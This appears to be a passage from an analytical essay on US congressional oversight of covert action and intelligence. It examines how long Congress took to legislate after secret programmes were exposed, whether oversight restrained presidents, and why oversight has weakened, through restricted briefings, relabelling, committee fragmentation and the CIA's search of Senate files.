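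But most of the questions in 1958 were about Soviet weapons and the CIA's failure to foresee events such as that year's coup in Iraq. Barrett found no record that the agency had briefed Congress in advance on any specific covert action before the Bay of Pigs. Some members wanted more covert operations. In 1951 a Wisconsin congressman who did not oversee the CIA persuaded Congress to publicly authorise $100 million for underground movements in communist countries, and Dulles told him that the agency did not need the money. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of *The CIA and Congress*, Barrett found that Congress often pushed harder for paramilitary operations than the CIA did. His evidence shows that Congress paid attention to the agency but mostly wanted better forecasts and bolder action, and saw little need for binding rules.

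### How long did Congress take?

The table below shows the delay in seven cases. "Exposure" means the first event that let the public know the government was engaged in the activity, whether or not anyone had done wrong. A "binding rule" is a statute aimed at the activity.

| Case | Secret start | Public exposure | First binding rule | Start to exposure | Exposure to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
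| Covert action | 1948 | April 1961 | December 1974 | 13 years | 13 years 8 months |
| SHAMROCK | August 1945 | November 1975 | October 1978 | 30 years 3 months | 2 years 11 months |
| Post-2001 surveillance | October 2001 | December 2005 | July 2008 | 4 years 2 months | 2 years 7 months |
| Armed drones | November 2002 | November 2002 | December 2013 | 2 days | 11 years 1 month |
| Atomic energy | 1942 | August 1945 | August 1946 | 3 years | 1 year |
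| Stealth aircraft | 1977 | 1980 | December 1987 | 3 years | 7 years |
| Cyber operations | 2010 | 2010 | January 2013 | None | About 3 years |

The total delay is the sum of the two intervals. For SHAMROCK, it was 33 years 2 months (30 years 3 months plus 2 years 11 months). It was about 27 years for covert action, 11 for drones, 10 for stealth, 7 for post-2001 surveillance, 4 for atomic energy and 3 for cyber operations. The median is 10 years, but the totals vary too widely for it to represent a typical case.

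Several of the start dates are debatable. SHAMROCK began under the Army, and counting from the creation of the NSA in 1952 cuts the wait for exposure from 30 years to 23. For atomic energy, the table starts with the Army's takeover of the bomb project in 1942. Starting instead with the uranium committee President Roosevelt set up in October 1939 nearly doubles the wait, to almost six years. The drone row begins with the first strike outside a war zone and would start a year earlier if it included Afghanistan. The date for cyber operations is the weakest because it marks the public creation of Cyber Command, not the military's first secret operation, which has no public date.

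The choice of exposure date matters even more. By April 1961, when the landing at the Bay of Pigs failed, any newspaper reader knew that the CIA tried to overthrow governments. If we count instead from the press reports about Chile in September 1974, the gap between exposure and law shrinks from almost 14 years to less than four months. If drones count as exposed only when President Obama acknowledged the strikes in Pakistan, in January 2012, their gap falls from 11 years to just under two. Choosing the last exposure before the law makes Congress seem to respond quickly, which makes the shock theory look stronger than it is.

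The rule dates also need care because some rules already existed in two of the cases. The 1978 surveillance law was in force when President Bush's 2001 order bypassed it, and the covert action rules covered CIA drone strikes from the first one. The post-2001 row uses the 2008 Act because the August 2007 law was temporary. Using the 2007 law shortens the gap to 1 year 8 months. The phone records programme began under the same 2001 order. *USA Today* reported in May 2006 that the NSA was collecting Americans' call records, but official confirmation came only with Snowden's leak in June 2013. Congress ended the programme in its original form in June 2015, two years after the confirmation and nine years after the first report.

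Under most of these adjustments, Congress still acted faster after exposure when the people harmed were in the United States. In both of the table's cases of domestic spying, it legislated within three years of exposure, however long the secret had lasted. The phone records are an exception if they count as exposed in 2006. When the people harmed were foreigners abroad, Congress took more than a decade from the first exposure. It passed the drone rule only after the government had killed an American citizen and senators had asked whether it could do so in the United States. This pattern fits Zegart's theory, since Americans can vote and sue, but it rests on very few cases.

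### Rules without a scandal

Congress can legislate without evidence of wrongdoing, as it did on atomic energy, stealth and cyber operations. In each case most members wanted the programme to succeed.

Goodwill towards a programme does not explain the rules, however, because the Congress that Barrett describes also favoured covert action in the 1950s and wrote none. Committees probably wrote rules when they stood to gain from them. In 1946 no committee controlled atomic energy, so a new law settled which one would. The armed services committees needed cost figures to defend the stealth bomber's budget, and reports on cyber operations strengthened their claim to a field that other committees wanted. The CIA's overseers in the 1950s already had sole oversight of the agency, and a formal rule would have obliged them to share it or do more work.

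Earlier scandals may still have helped create oversight. Congress passed the stealth rules in December 1987, after that year's Iran-Contra hearings had made members distrust official assurances. It copied the 2017 rule on individual cyber operations from one it had written during the argument over drones. Only the oversight of atomic energy came before all the scandals, and it followed Hiroshima, a larger disclosure than any other secret programme has had.

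### Scandals without a rule

Mike Mansfield's proposal for a joint intelligence committee had no scandal behind it, and it failed. He first offered it in 1953 and reintroduced it in 1954 and 1955. A commission under former President Hoover endorsed it, and the Senate Rules Committee approved it by 7 votes to 2 in early 1956. A third of the Senate, at least 32 members, had co-sponsored it, according to Snider. Only 27 senators voted for it that April, so at least five co-sponsors voted against it or did not vote. Eisenhower had created a White House board to review the CIA, which let him argue that the agency already had oversight. Voting for the bill also meant defying Richard Russell and other powerful chairmen, a greater political risk than co-sponsoring it.

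At first, public failures did little more to create oversight. In May 1958 Indonesian forces shot down a bomber that was supporting rebels and captured its American pilot, Allen Pope, along with papers linking him to the CIA. Eisenhower had said publicly a few weeks earlier that the United States was neutral. Congress left its oversight as it was, though the administration changed its policy towards Indonesia.

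The Bay of Pigs was a much bigger embarrassment, and several members responded with new bills for a joint committee. Mansfield, by then the Senate majority leader and an ally of President Kennedy, would not support them. He told the press that "this is no time for a congressional investigation". Kennedy appointed a retired general, Maxwell Taylor, to lead an inquiry with access to CIA records that Congress could not see. Within three weeks, Kennedy had also revived Eisenhower's review board. The CIA's House overseers had heard about the plan in advance, so they could hardly complain of being deceived. They mostly blamed the administration for failing to provide air cover.

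In February 1967 *Ramparts*, a left-wing magazine, revealed that the CIA had secretly funded the international work of the largest American students' association since the early 1950s. The money passed through private foundations and covered travel to conferences, where the students were meant to counter communist youth groups. The scandal extended to American universities, and eight Democratic congressmen wrote to President Lyndon Johnson calling the programme "an unconscionable extension of power". But the CIA's director, Richard Helms, had learned of the articles and briefed all four subcommittees before publication.

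Johnson appointed a committee of three, including Helms, to examine the CIA's links with private groups. Six weeks later, on 29 March, Johnson's *Statement by the President Concerning the Report* (1967) accepted its report. The new policy barred federal agencies from giving "any covert financial assistance or support, direct or indirect" to American educational or voluntary organisations, in the words of the Committee on Overseas Voluntary Activities. Payments had to stop by the end of the year. *Ramparts* therefore changed what the CIA was allowed to do, and did so faster than any case in the table. But the president had made the rule himself, so a later president could drop it without asking Congress.

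The presidents in 1956, 1961 and 1967 all offered a review or reform of their own, which gave members who did not want a fight a reason to stop. The subcommittee chairmen also still controlled what reached a vote, even as late as 1971. That year Senator Stuart Symington revealed that the CIA had been running a "secret war" in Laos, where it directed tens of thousands of tribesmen against communist forces. Senators proposed bills to ban CIA paramilitary operations or publish the agency's budget, but John Stennis, who had succeeded Russell as the agency's chief overseer, blocked them all. He said that if you wanted an intelligence agency, you had to "shut your eyes some and take what is coming". Congress did cap American spending in Laos, but the amendment did not mention the CIA.

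### What had changed by 1974

Three years later the same chairman, Stennis, tried to stop the Hughes-Ryan amendment and failed. He was no more curious than before. According to Johnson, when the CIA's director tried to give him a full account of operations abroad in 1973, Stennis answered, "No, no, my boy, don't tell me." But his committee's chief counsel warned the CIA that "we couldn't hold off the younger Senators much longer".

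At the end of 1971 the CIA's legislative counsel, John Maury, reported that the power structure that had shielded the agency for 25 years was "in a state of flux". Russell had died that January. The four chairmen now in charge of the CIA were all over 70, and some members below them on the committees resented the secrecy. House Democrats had just limited each member to one subcommittee chairmanship, which opened posts to younger members and put Lucien Nedzi in charge of overseeing the CIA. Maury wrote this almost three years before the reports about Chile, so the scandal cannot have caused the change he described.

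The outgoing Congress, whose newer members had arrived during the Vietnam War, passed Hughes-Ryan, which became law before the Democrats elected in November 1974 took office in January 1975. Those Democrats, who won their seats after Nixon's resignation, often get credit for the reforms, but they could have affected only what followed, including the Church and Pike inquiries.

Vietnam had made members doubt what presidents told them about foreign operations, and Watergate made that doubt acceptable. Nixon's aides had tried to use the CIA to obstruct the FBI's investigation of the burglary. The inquiries cleared the agency of knowingly taking part, but they also allowed congressional investigators to read CIA files and interview its employees for the first time. When the reports about Chile appeared, a month after Nixon resigned, Gerald Ford was in a weak position to offer the kind of substitute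 that had satisfied Congress in 1961 and 1967. His administration tried to soften the amendment but failed. In January 1975 he created a commission under Vice President Rockefeller to investigate domestic spying, but both chambers still set up their own investigations.

Divided government is a weaker explanation. In 1974 Democrats controlled Congress under a Republican president, whereas in 1961 and 1967 they also held the presidency and had little wish to damage their own president. Yet government was also divided in 1956, 1958 and 1971, when reform failed or achieved little. Congress passed five of the seven first rules in the table when the president's opponents held at least one chamber. The exceptions are the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the surveillance law of 1978. This is weak evidence, because all five date from the period since 1969, and the president's party has lacked full control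 of Congress for most of that time.

The evidence best fits the view that the decline of the old chairmen and the distrust left by Vietnam and Watergate made it possible for Congress to act, and that the scandal determined when it did. These causes are hard to separate further because they all came within a few years of each other and 1974 is the only case to study.

### What the table leaves out

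Seven cases are too few for firm conclusions, and they are not independent, because Congress copied rules from one field to another and several of the same committees appear throughout. "Covert action" is a single row, although it covers hundreds of operations, most of which were never individually exposed or given their own rule.

Well-known cases are also more likely to be studied. Snider says he chose episodes that were already public where he could, because the chance of getting anything else declassified was "practically nil". Other historians face a similar obstacle. Despite Barrett's years in the archives, his book does not mention whether Congress knew about CORONA, the first American spy satellite programme, which began in 1956 and which the government kept secret until 1995.

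The missing cases could bias the intervals in either direction. The table leaves out programmes that are still secret and those that ended without being exposed, so the intervals may look too short. But it may also leave out cases of early oversight, which would make the intervals look too long. If a committee learned of a new programme in its first month, asked sensible questions and had its concerns met, there would have been almost nothing for a journalist to find.

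## Does oversight change what the executive does?

Committees have few recorded victories over covert action, and there are two opposite explanations for this. Legislators may approve most of what presidents bring them. Or officials may drop their riskiest plans before any legislator hears of them because they expect awkward questions, in which case a committee could have great influence while hardly ever objecting. Counting objections cannot show which explanation is right. Better evidence comes from how often presidents chose covert action and from records of what their advisers told each other in private.

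### Counting speeches and coups

Nedal and Schramm (2025), in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, asked whether presidents started fewer covert attempts to overthrow foreign governments when Congress paid more attention to the intelligence agencies. They used an existing list of every known attempt from 1947 to 1989. To measure attention, they collected about 1.8 million House and Senate floor speeches from 1945 to 1991. They picked out those that mentioned the CIA or intelligence activities and used a computer model to sort them into ten topics based on which words tended to occur together. The largest topic was oversight of the agencies. Its estimated share of all floor speeches in a year was their measure for that year.

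Most of the tests treated each country in each year as one observation and measured whether the United States began a covert attempt there. They allowed for the time since the last attempt in that country, the president in office, his approval rating, election years and divided government. A fuller version added facts about the target, such as whether it was a democracy and whether the Soviet Union was running its own covert operation there. Another test treated each year as one observation.

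A negative coefficient in the table means that more attention went with fewer attempts. The p-value, calculated from the published t statistics, is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if attention made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Test | Observations | Coefficient for attention | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 5,050 | −0.754 | 0.007 |
| Adding domestic politics | 5,050 | −0.731 | 0.02 |
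| Adding facts about the target | 5,032 | −0.595 | 0.06 |
| One observation per year | 43 | −0.717 | 0.03 |
| Facts about the target, attention averaged over two years | 5,032 | −0.560 | 0.13 |
| One observation per year, attention averaged over two years | 43 | −0.664 | 0.08 |

The third row gives the study's main estimate of the size of the effect. When attention was at its 90th percentile, the chance of a new attempt in a given country was less than one-third of the chance when attention was at its 10th percentile. The difference is large, but the coefficient falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and averaging attention over two years weakens the result further.

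The 5,050 observations also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Attention has only one value a year, the same for Chile as for France, so the data contain just 43 values of it. Nedal and Schramm acknowledge this, and ran the yearly test for that reason. But 43 years is not much data for estimating about a dozen coefficients.

Divided government made no clear difference in Nedal and Schramm's main tests. An earlier study by Gregory Smith had found that it restrained presidents before the reforms of the 1970s. Nedal and Schramm found duplicate records in Smith's data, and the effect lost statistical significance in the main models once the duplicates were removed. The reforms also don't explain the pattern of covert attempts well. Attempts were already falling before Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan amendment in 1974, and they increased again under Reagan, when both intelligence committees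 were in place. Nedal and Schramm conclude that formal rules depend on legislators paying attention, and that this attention can restrain a president even without the rules.

The statistics alone cannot show that attention caused the decline. They do count against the explanation that covert operations merely drew criticism, because attention and operations should then have risen together. But the Vietnam War could have made members speak out more and presidents more cautious at the same time. Nixon started markedly fewer attempts than Reagan and George H. W. Bush even after accounting for attention, which suggests that other factors also mattered. Floor speeches also leave out what members say in closed hearings, so the study does not directly test whether briefing a committee restrains anyone. Nedal and Schramm avoid strong causal claims from the numbers and rely on government archives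 to show how attention worked.

### What officials told each other

The archives show that officials worried about Congress before any law required them to report covert action to it. In mid-1973, the Nixon administration was deciding how much to help Salvador Allende's opponents in Chile while a Senate subcommittee investigated an American company's earlier dealings with the CIA there. One State Department official said the risk of exposure was "centered here rather than in Chile". In August, the 40 Committee, the group of senior officials that approved covert actions, continued paying the opposition but did not take on new partners or make firmer commitments to coup plotters. Chilean officers still overthrew Allende the next month.

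The records on Angola are more explicit. In February 1975 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told the 40 Committee that the administration would authorise no covert operations until it had sorted out the duty to brief six committees. By July Ford was ready to help two of the factions in Angola's civil war, and William Colby, the CIA's director, wanted to send them money to buy their own weapons. "I'm scared of the Congress on this," he said. He also advised against asking for a larger sum while the House was working on the CIA's budget. In December, Kissinger suggested paying for mercenaries through France and sending a transport aircraft to carry them. William Schaufele, a senior diplomat, replied that the uproar in Congress made this impossible.

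These remarks are good evidence because the officials were speaking privately and had no reason to flatter Congress. But Colby had other doubts too. He had warned Ford in June that the Soviet Union would match any American aid and that there would be "no happy ending". Ford approved the operation anyway, and the CIA eventually supplied arms. Fear of Congress probably kept the operation smaller but did not prevent it.

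### The bans on aid to Angola

Congress then stopped the operation with two laws. John Tunney, a California Democrat, sponsored the ban that Ford signed in February 1976, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 94th Congress > Senate > Vote 611*, although Snider credits it to Dick Clark. Tunney's amendment to the annual defence spending bill limited American activity in Angola to gathering intelligence. The Senate passed it 54 to 22 on 19 December 1975, after three days of debate. Time reported that during the debate Charles Percy, a Republican, complained that the United States was "getting in bed with South Africa".

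The Clark amendment became law in June 1976. According to a document in the Ford Library, it went further than the Tunney amendment because it prohibited "any assistance", whereas Tunney's covered only money from that year's defence budget. A president who wanted to help an Angolan faction would now need Congress to pass a law allowing it.

The two bans affected more than weapons. In 1977 Stansfield Turner, President Carter's CIA director, advised that Tunney's wording was vague enough to cast doubt on any covert action in Angola, even propaganda against the Cuban troops there. When the administration sounded out members of Congress about doing more, someone leaked the conversations, and the administration had to deny publicly that it wanted a new programme. But Nedal and Schramm report that the Carter and Reagan administrations encouraged South Africa, Zaire and Saudi Arabia to help UNITA,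 one of the factions that Ford had backed. The law therefore limited direct American involvement more than it limited the help UNITA received.

Congress repealed the Clark amendment in 1985, after several failed attempts. Only 34 senators voted to keep it, according to The Intercept (2021), and the Reagan administration soon planned $15 million in covert aid to UNITA. In March 1986 a new finding added weapons. Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House intelligence committee, argued that covert action should support a policy the public already understood, not change policy in secret. He proposed barring the aid until Congress had openly debated and approved it. The House rejected his proposal 229 to 186, and the aid grew.

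### When members objected

Other objections had just as little effect. Before the Bay of Pigs, William Fulbright wrote to President Kennedy urging him to call off the invasion. Kennedy invited him to a meeting at the State Department, listened to his misgivings and went ahead. In 1970 Fulbright appeared to know about the CIA's propaganda campaign in Chile. Richard Helms, the agency's director, recalled in his memoir that Fulbright told him he would expose any attempt to upset the election. The campaign continued, and Nixon later expanded it.

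Members had more influence when the executive needed something from them. In 1968 the Johnson administration wanted the CIA to expand a programme to improve living conditions in the South Vietnamese countryside. The leaders of the two appropriations subcommittees that oversaw the agency were worried about its budget, so they cut off its money for the work and left the Pentagon to decide whether to pay for it. They did this without a vote of either chamber or any reporting law. The second Boland amendment also cut off money, though Reagan's staff then evaded it in the Iran-Contra affair.

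A nearly unanimous committee could also get results, but the results did not always last. In 1988 President Reagan signed a finding that let the CIA work with Panamanian officers to remove the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, by force if necessary. The Senate intelligence committee voted 13 to 1 to ask Reagan to withdraw the finding because it feared the officers might kill Noriega. The administration promised to warn Noriega if it learned that its partners planned to assassinate him. The next year President Bush told the committee that the promise no longer applied, and the committee said it had never meant to require a warning.

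In October 1989 a group of Panamanian officers tried to overthrow Manuel Noriega and failed. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, blamed the Senate Intelligence Committee for limiting what the administration could do. Its chairman, David Boren, replied that the committee had given the administration all the money and authority it asked for. The United States invaded Panama that December, so even if the committee did restrain the covert operation against Noriega, it did not keep the president from using force.

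Congress has also pushed presidents to do more. Around 1984 Representative Charles Wilson secured an extra $40 million for the Afghan rebels fighting Soviet troops, mostly for an anti-aircraft gun that the CIA considered unsuitable. In 1995 Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, added $18 million for a covert programme to change Iran's behaviour, over the Clinton administration's initial objections. The plan leaked before Clinton signed the bill, and Iran's parliament set up a $20 million fund to counter it.

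Snider thinks most administrations back down if a committee still opposes a plan after a full discussion, though he admits that this "has not happened very often". The public cases suggest that a member's objection matters mainly when the president needs that member's vote or expects the committee to refuse money. Fulbright could offer only advice, and Hamilton, though a committee chairman, did not have a majority in the House.

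### Approval without control

Sceptics can accept all these cases and still argue that oversight mostly helps the executive. Legislators often hear of an operation after it has begun or too late to change it. Those who hear in time may be unable to ask an expert whether it is lawful or likely to work, as Jay Rockefeller found when the White House briefed him on warrantless surveillance. They may not see the legal reasoning either. Goldsmith's *Krass on Numerous National Security Law Issues* notes that Caroline Krass, a nominee for CIA general counsel, defended the practice of not regularly giving the Senate committee the Justice Department's legal opinions.

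Briefing a committee also protects the executive. It has met its legal duty to report, and if the operation goes wrong it can say that Congress knew, as Alberto Gonzales later did about the surveillance programme. If the committee learns enough to share the blame but too little to judge the plan, the public may be worse off than if the committee had heard nothing, because people will assume that someone has checked.

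Officials who expect questions can also become more secretive. In April 1979 Carter's advisers wanted to help Afghan rebels but feared that a report to Congress would leak. To put off telling the committees, they drafted a finding but delayed the president's signature until the CIA had confirmed that Pakistan would cooperate.

A commentary on the website of the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights applies the sceptical argument to Timber Sycamore, the CIA's programme to support Syrian rebels in the 2010s. It found no evidence in press investigations or memoirs that the committees had used their powers to prevent, end or seriously modify the operation. Such sources would probably mention a public fight over money, but would be less likely to mention a plan that the CIA had quietly dropped before briefing anyone.

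### Expecting to be asked

Robert Gates, a former CIA director, claimed that officials did drop such plans. In his 1996 memoir, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, he recalled nearly twenty years of secret White House meetings under five presidents. He thought "some awfully crazy schemes might well have been approved" if those present had not expected hard questions from Congress. Gates was there, but the quoted passage does not name the schemes, so nobody can check whether Congress was the reason they were not approved. The Angola records are stronger evidence because they give the date, the proposal and the objection.

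Jack Goldsmith makes a broader version of this argument. He ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004 and was among the lawyers who refused to approve part of the surveillance programme. Goldsmith (2007) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the Bush administration had paid "scrupulous attention to law", and that nothing significant happened in the military or intelligence agencies without a lawyer's approval. The CIA had more than 100 lawyers and the Pentagon more than 10,000.

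But needing a lawyer's approval can restrain an agency, and getting it can give the agency legal cover. Officials had relied on legal approval for the surveillance programme for more than two years before the lawyers refused it in 2004. That refusal supports Goldsmith's argument, but it came from inside the executive.

Goldsmith later extended the argument in his book *Power and Constraint*, which credits lawsuits, requests for government records and press investigations, as well as Congress, with making officials explain themselves. According to a review by the Federation of American Scientists, everyone he interviewed, inside and outside government, believed they were losing the contest over counterterrorism policy. Goldsmith called this "a harmonious system of mutual frustration" and took it as a sign of health.

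The sceptics could still be partly right on Goldsmith's account, because he thinks this pressure produced a consensus about which powers a president may use, and that the consensus helps explain why Obama kept so many of Bush's policies. The same scrutiny could therefore have limited some practices and made the rest more acceptable. A reviewer for the Federalist Society called Goldsmith's explanation of Obama's choices debatable and his confidence in the process simply incorrect.

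The evidence supports a modest version of Goldsmith's view. Officials took Congress into account, and in Chile and Angola this affected how they acted. But they worried most about leaks, public debate and losing funding. There is much less evidence that they feared confidential briefings to a few legislators who could not act on what they heard.

### A better test

To test properly whether oversight changes what the executive does, researchers would need to start with proposals, including abandoned ones, because a list of operations that went ahead leaves out any plans that oversight stopped. For each proposal, they would need the draft from before officials consulted Congress, a record of who heard about it and what they asked, and the final version. Much of this material is still classified, so studying recent cases would require researchers with security clearances or an inspector general.

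Researchers would also need a change in oversight that did not coincide with a change in the president's reasons for acting. One candidate is the December 2013 rule that required notice of individual military drone strikes. The rule did not apply to the CIA, so researchers could compare the military's strikes with the CIA's. The comparison would be imperfect, because Obama was trying to move strikes from the CIA to the military at the time.

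Finally, the outcomes researchers measure should include an operation's size, timing and methods, as Nedal and Schramm recommend, and whether an ally or another agency took over the work. Otherwise, in a study of Angola after 1976, they would count the drop in American aid as restraint and miss the help that Washington encouraged South Africa to give.

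## Why does oversight weaken after it is built?

Most of the rules that Congress had written for covert action by 1991 are still law, and it has since added many more for the military. Yet for two decades, members of the committees that receive reports under these rules have complained that they learn less than the law was meant to ensure. Presidents and agencies have limited what members learn by using exceptions already in the rules and their own control of the files. They seldom needed new legislation to do this, and Congress's habits often helped them.

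### Narrow notice

Congress created the Gang of Eight procedure in 1980 for what it called "rare" cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, the procedure's sponsors expected the eight congressional leaders to hear of a covert operation first and then decide for themselves when to tell the full committees. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill on the Senate floor, said the committees would write procedures for telling their members, but their published rules contain none. Any procedures in use appear to have come from the executive branch, at its insistence.

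Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, complained in 2006 that members at these briefings "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss what they hear with committee colleagues. No statute clearly imposes those limits. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* concludes that arguably nothing in the law stops a chair from sharing such a briefing with the committee, and that some chairs have done so. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* calls the ban "more a matter of convention than a binding requirement". But the executive has a way to enforce the convention, because a chair who ignores it risks being told less next time.

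The practice also spread beyond covert action. For sensitive intelligence gathering, agencies often brief only the Gang of Four, the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. No law or committee rule provides for this. The custom is older than the committees, and their first leaders accepted it. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee under President Carter, recalled that he and Barry Goldwater kept some of what they heard to themselves and passed other matters on. The Bush administration followed the same custom when it first briefed Congress on warrantless surveillance. Silvestre Reyes, a former chair of the House committee, said that because the administration and the agencies "called the shots" under Bush, he could bring neither lawyers nor subject experts to restricted briefings.

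The CIA's interrogation programme shows how long briefings could stay restricted to a few members. In 2002 the agency began using methods such as waterboarding on terrorism suspects in secret prisons. It told the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee in September of that year, after interrogators had already used the methods. It did not brief the other members until September 2006, on the day President Bush made the programme public. Officials later disagreed about which rules had applied. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Dennis Blair, President Obama's first director of national intelligence, told senators that the programme was not a covert action, so briefings should not have been limited to the Gang of Eight. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, took a different view.

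In 2009 the House committee tried to let the committees, instead of the president, decide who would attend restricted briefings. Obama's advisers threatened a veto, and Congress settled for rules requiring written reasons and a review after 180 days. These rules do not seem to have ended the habit of restricting briefings. A congressional aide told Hathaway and colleagues, whose article appeared in 2021, that the executive was increasingly reporting activities only to the Gang of Eight. One aide's impression is thin evidence, but there is no public count to check it against. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service still listed as open questions whether presidents had confined the procedure to covert action and whether they had given their reasons.

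### Relabelling

If the CIA secretly arms and directs foreign fighters, the rules on covert action apply. The Pentagon can do something similar under Section 127e of Title 10, which lets special operations forces pay foreign forces that support American counterterrorism missions. A Green Beret described the relationship as "less, 'We're helping you,' and more, 'You're doing our bidding.'" Special Operations Command reportedly spent nearly $80 million on 21 such programmes in 2017.

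The Pentagon has to report to Congress on Section 127e programmes, which support proxy forces, but Hathaway and colleagues found that the reports usually reach only a few members and aides. Tommy Ross, a former congressional aide, said that the members and aides who work on diplomacy and foreign aid are generally not told about the programmes, although a proxy force can affect both.

Congress created this authority, so using it does not evade the law. Problems arise when a mission changes but keeps its old label. The American soldiers who died in Niger in 2017 were there under an authority to "train and equip" local forces, which Senator Tim Kaine called "a fig leaf". He questioned whether the military was respecting the limits Congress had set. Congress has also relabelled operations itself. In 2018 it classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities, which all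 but ended the intelligence committees' claim to oversee them.

### Fragmentation

Hathaway and colleagues conclude that the armed services, intelligence and foreign relations committees each receive their own stream of reports, and that no member sees all of them. In 2014, for example, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported a bill to train and equip Syrian rebels. The CIA had begun its own secret programme for the rebels, Timber Sycamore, the year before, and reportedly spent more than $1 billion on it over four years. According to a former aide, the committee's chair and ranking member knew no details of the programme, so they considered the bill without knowing how much help the government was already giving.

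The House Foreign Affairs Committee considered a large aid package for Pakistan while the CIA was carrying out drone strikes there. Its chair, Howard Berman, eventually learned of the strikes officially, but he could not discuss them with the rest of the committee.

Committees help maintain these barriers. Daniel Rosenthal, a former counterterrorism director on the National Security Council staff, wrote that committees "actively lobby the executive branch" to withhold information from each other. Party rules bar Republican senators from sitting on both the armed services and foreign relations committees. Agencies benefit from these divisions because they can cooperate with the committees that control their budgets and stall the others.

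Much of this account comes from anonymous interviews with people who found the system frustrating. But the Senate Intelligence Committee publicly made the same complaint in August 2026, reporting that barriers between military and intelligence special access programmes in space "impede oversight". It also praised the defence committees for supporting one-time access to some military programmes, which shows that committees can cooperate when they choose to.

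### Experience and money

The 9/11 Commission warned in 2004 that strengthening congressional oversight might be "among the most difficult and important" of its recommendations. It wanted members of the intelligence committees to serve long enough to learn the subject, and the committees to control money as well as policy.

In October 2004 the Senate accepted the easier half of the proposed changes. It ended the eight-year limit on serving on its intelligence committee, gave each member of the committee a dedicated aide, and created a subcommittee for oversight. It also voted overwhelmingly for a separate subcommittee to handle intelligence spending. The defence spending subcommittee, which would have lost that work, opposed the change, and the Senate never created the new subcommittee. Three years later the intelligence committee and the appropriators agreed instead to let their staff attend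 each other's intelligence hearings. Christopher Bond, a former vice-chair of the intelligence committee, called the agreement "weak". The House created a joint panel of appropriators and intelligence committee members in 2007 and abolished it in 2011.

As a result, Grossman and Simon explain, the intelligence committees see the most secret material but do not write the agencies' spending bills, and the appropriators who do often know less. Intelligence officials prefer dealing with the appropriators. Intelligence made up only about 11 per cent of the defence budget in 2018, so the defence spending subcommittees had plenty of other work.

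Turnover makes the gap worse because agencies rarely volunteer information, so members need experience to get it. Mike DeWine, a former member of the Senate committee, said that officials do answer, "but you have to ask the right questions". Some accounts say the House also dropped its limit on service, but the Congressional Research Service described an eight-year limit as still in force in 2018.

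### Sympathy and party

Members of Congress can come to represent the agencies they oversee. A former aide told Hathaway and colleagues about a country where the CIA and the Pentagon were running parallel operations and each wanted the other out. The agencies "played members off each other", and members called the White House to ask why the rival agency was involved. Several people also thought the armed services committees were too friendly to the military and not demanding enough. If they are right, Congress has weakened oversight by sending most of its new reports on drones and cyber operations to those committees.

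Party loyalty also weakens oversight. The minority party cannot issue subpoenas on its own, and secrecy makes it hard to build public pressure instead. In 2003 Henry Waxman, the senior Democrat on a House oversight committee, asked the Bush administration how it had handled a false report that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. According to Grossman and Simon, he got a response only after the Republican majority asked too.

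The majority may also scrutinize the other party's presidents more closely. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2026 report, Tom Cotton and four other Republicans criticized President Biden's director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, for not telling Congress of any changes in intelligence support for Israel during the war in Gaza. The secretary of defense had told Congress about pauses in weapons shipments to Israel. The five senators admitted that Congress had never put the director under the notification rules that cover military aid. Their complaint is partisan, but it is also good evidence that officials with a written duty to notify Congress will do so, while those who are only expected to be open may not.

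### The study of CIA interrogation

The Senate committee's longest investigation of the CIA depended on the agency's cooperation at almost every stage. In December 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Committee aides read the written records of those sessions, and in March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to study the whole interrogation programme. That August the attorney general widened a criminal inquiry into the interrogations. Republicans then withdrew from the study, arguing that CIA officers who feared prosecution would not talk to the committee. The Democratic staff continued the study using only documents.

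The CIA made the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff work in a building it had leased in Virginia, on computers it supplied. It paid contractors to check each document before releasing it, and eventually handed over more than six million pages. The agency had agreed to set aside a separate part of the network for the staff's own work. In 2010, the staff found that about 900 documents or pages they had been using were gone. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, later said that the CIA first denied removing them, then blamed its contractors, and then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied.

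The aides also found an internal CIA review of the same records. According to Feinstein, it reached some of the same harsh conclusions as the committee, which the CIA disputed in its official reply in 2013. Remembering the earlier removals, the aides took a printed copy of part of the review to a secure room in the Senate. The CIA suspected the aides had obtained the review improperly. In January 2014 its director, John Brennan, told Feinstein that the agency had searched the committee's side of the network.

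The CIA's acting general counsel then asked the Justice Department to consider whether the Senate staff had committed a crime. His own name appeared in the study more than 1,600 times. Feinstein took the dispute to the Senate floor on 11 March and said the agency might have violated the constitutional separation of powers. Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked the Senate. In July the agency's own inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and that the accusation against the staff rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody on either side, and a review board that Brennan had appointed recommended no discipline.

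The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, after arguing with the administration for months over deletions. The full study, which runs to more than 6,700 pages, remains secret. When Republicans took over the Senate the next month, the new chair, Richard Burr, asked executive agencies to return their copies. The study still had an effect, since in 2015 Congress limited every agency to the interrogation methods in the Army's published manual. But the committee learned of the search only because Brennan disclosed it, and relied on an inspector general to establish what had happened.

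### Fewer watchdogs and fewer conversations

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Pentagon and the State Department. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, and he gave neither. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors who had sued because Trump could give the required notice and dismiss them again.

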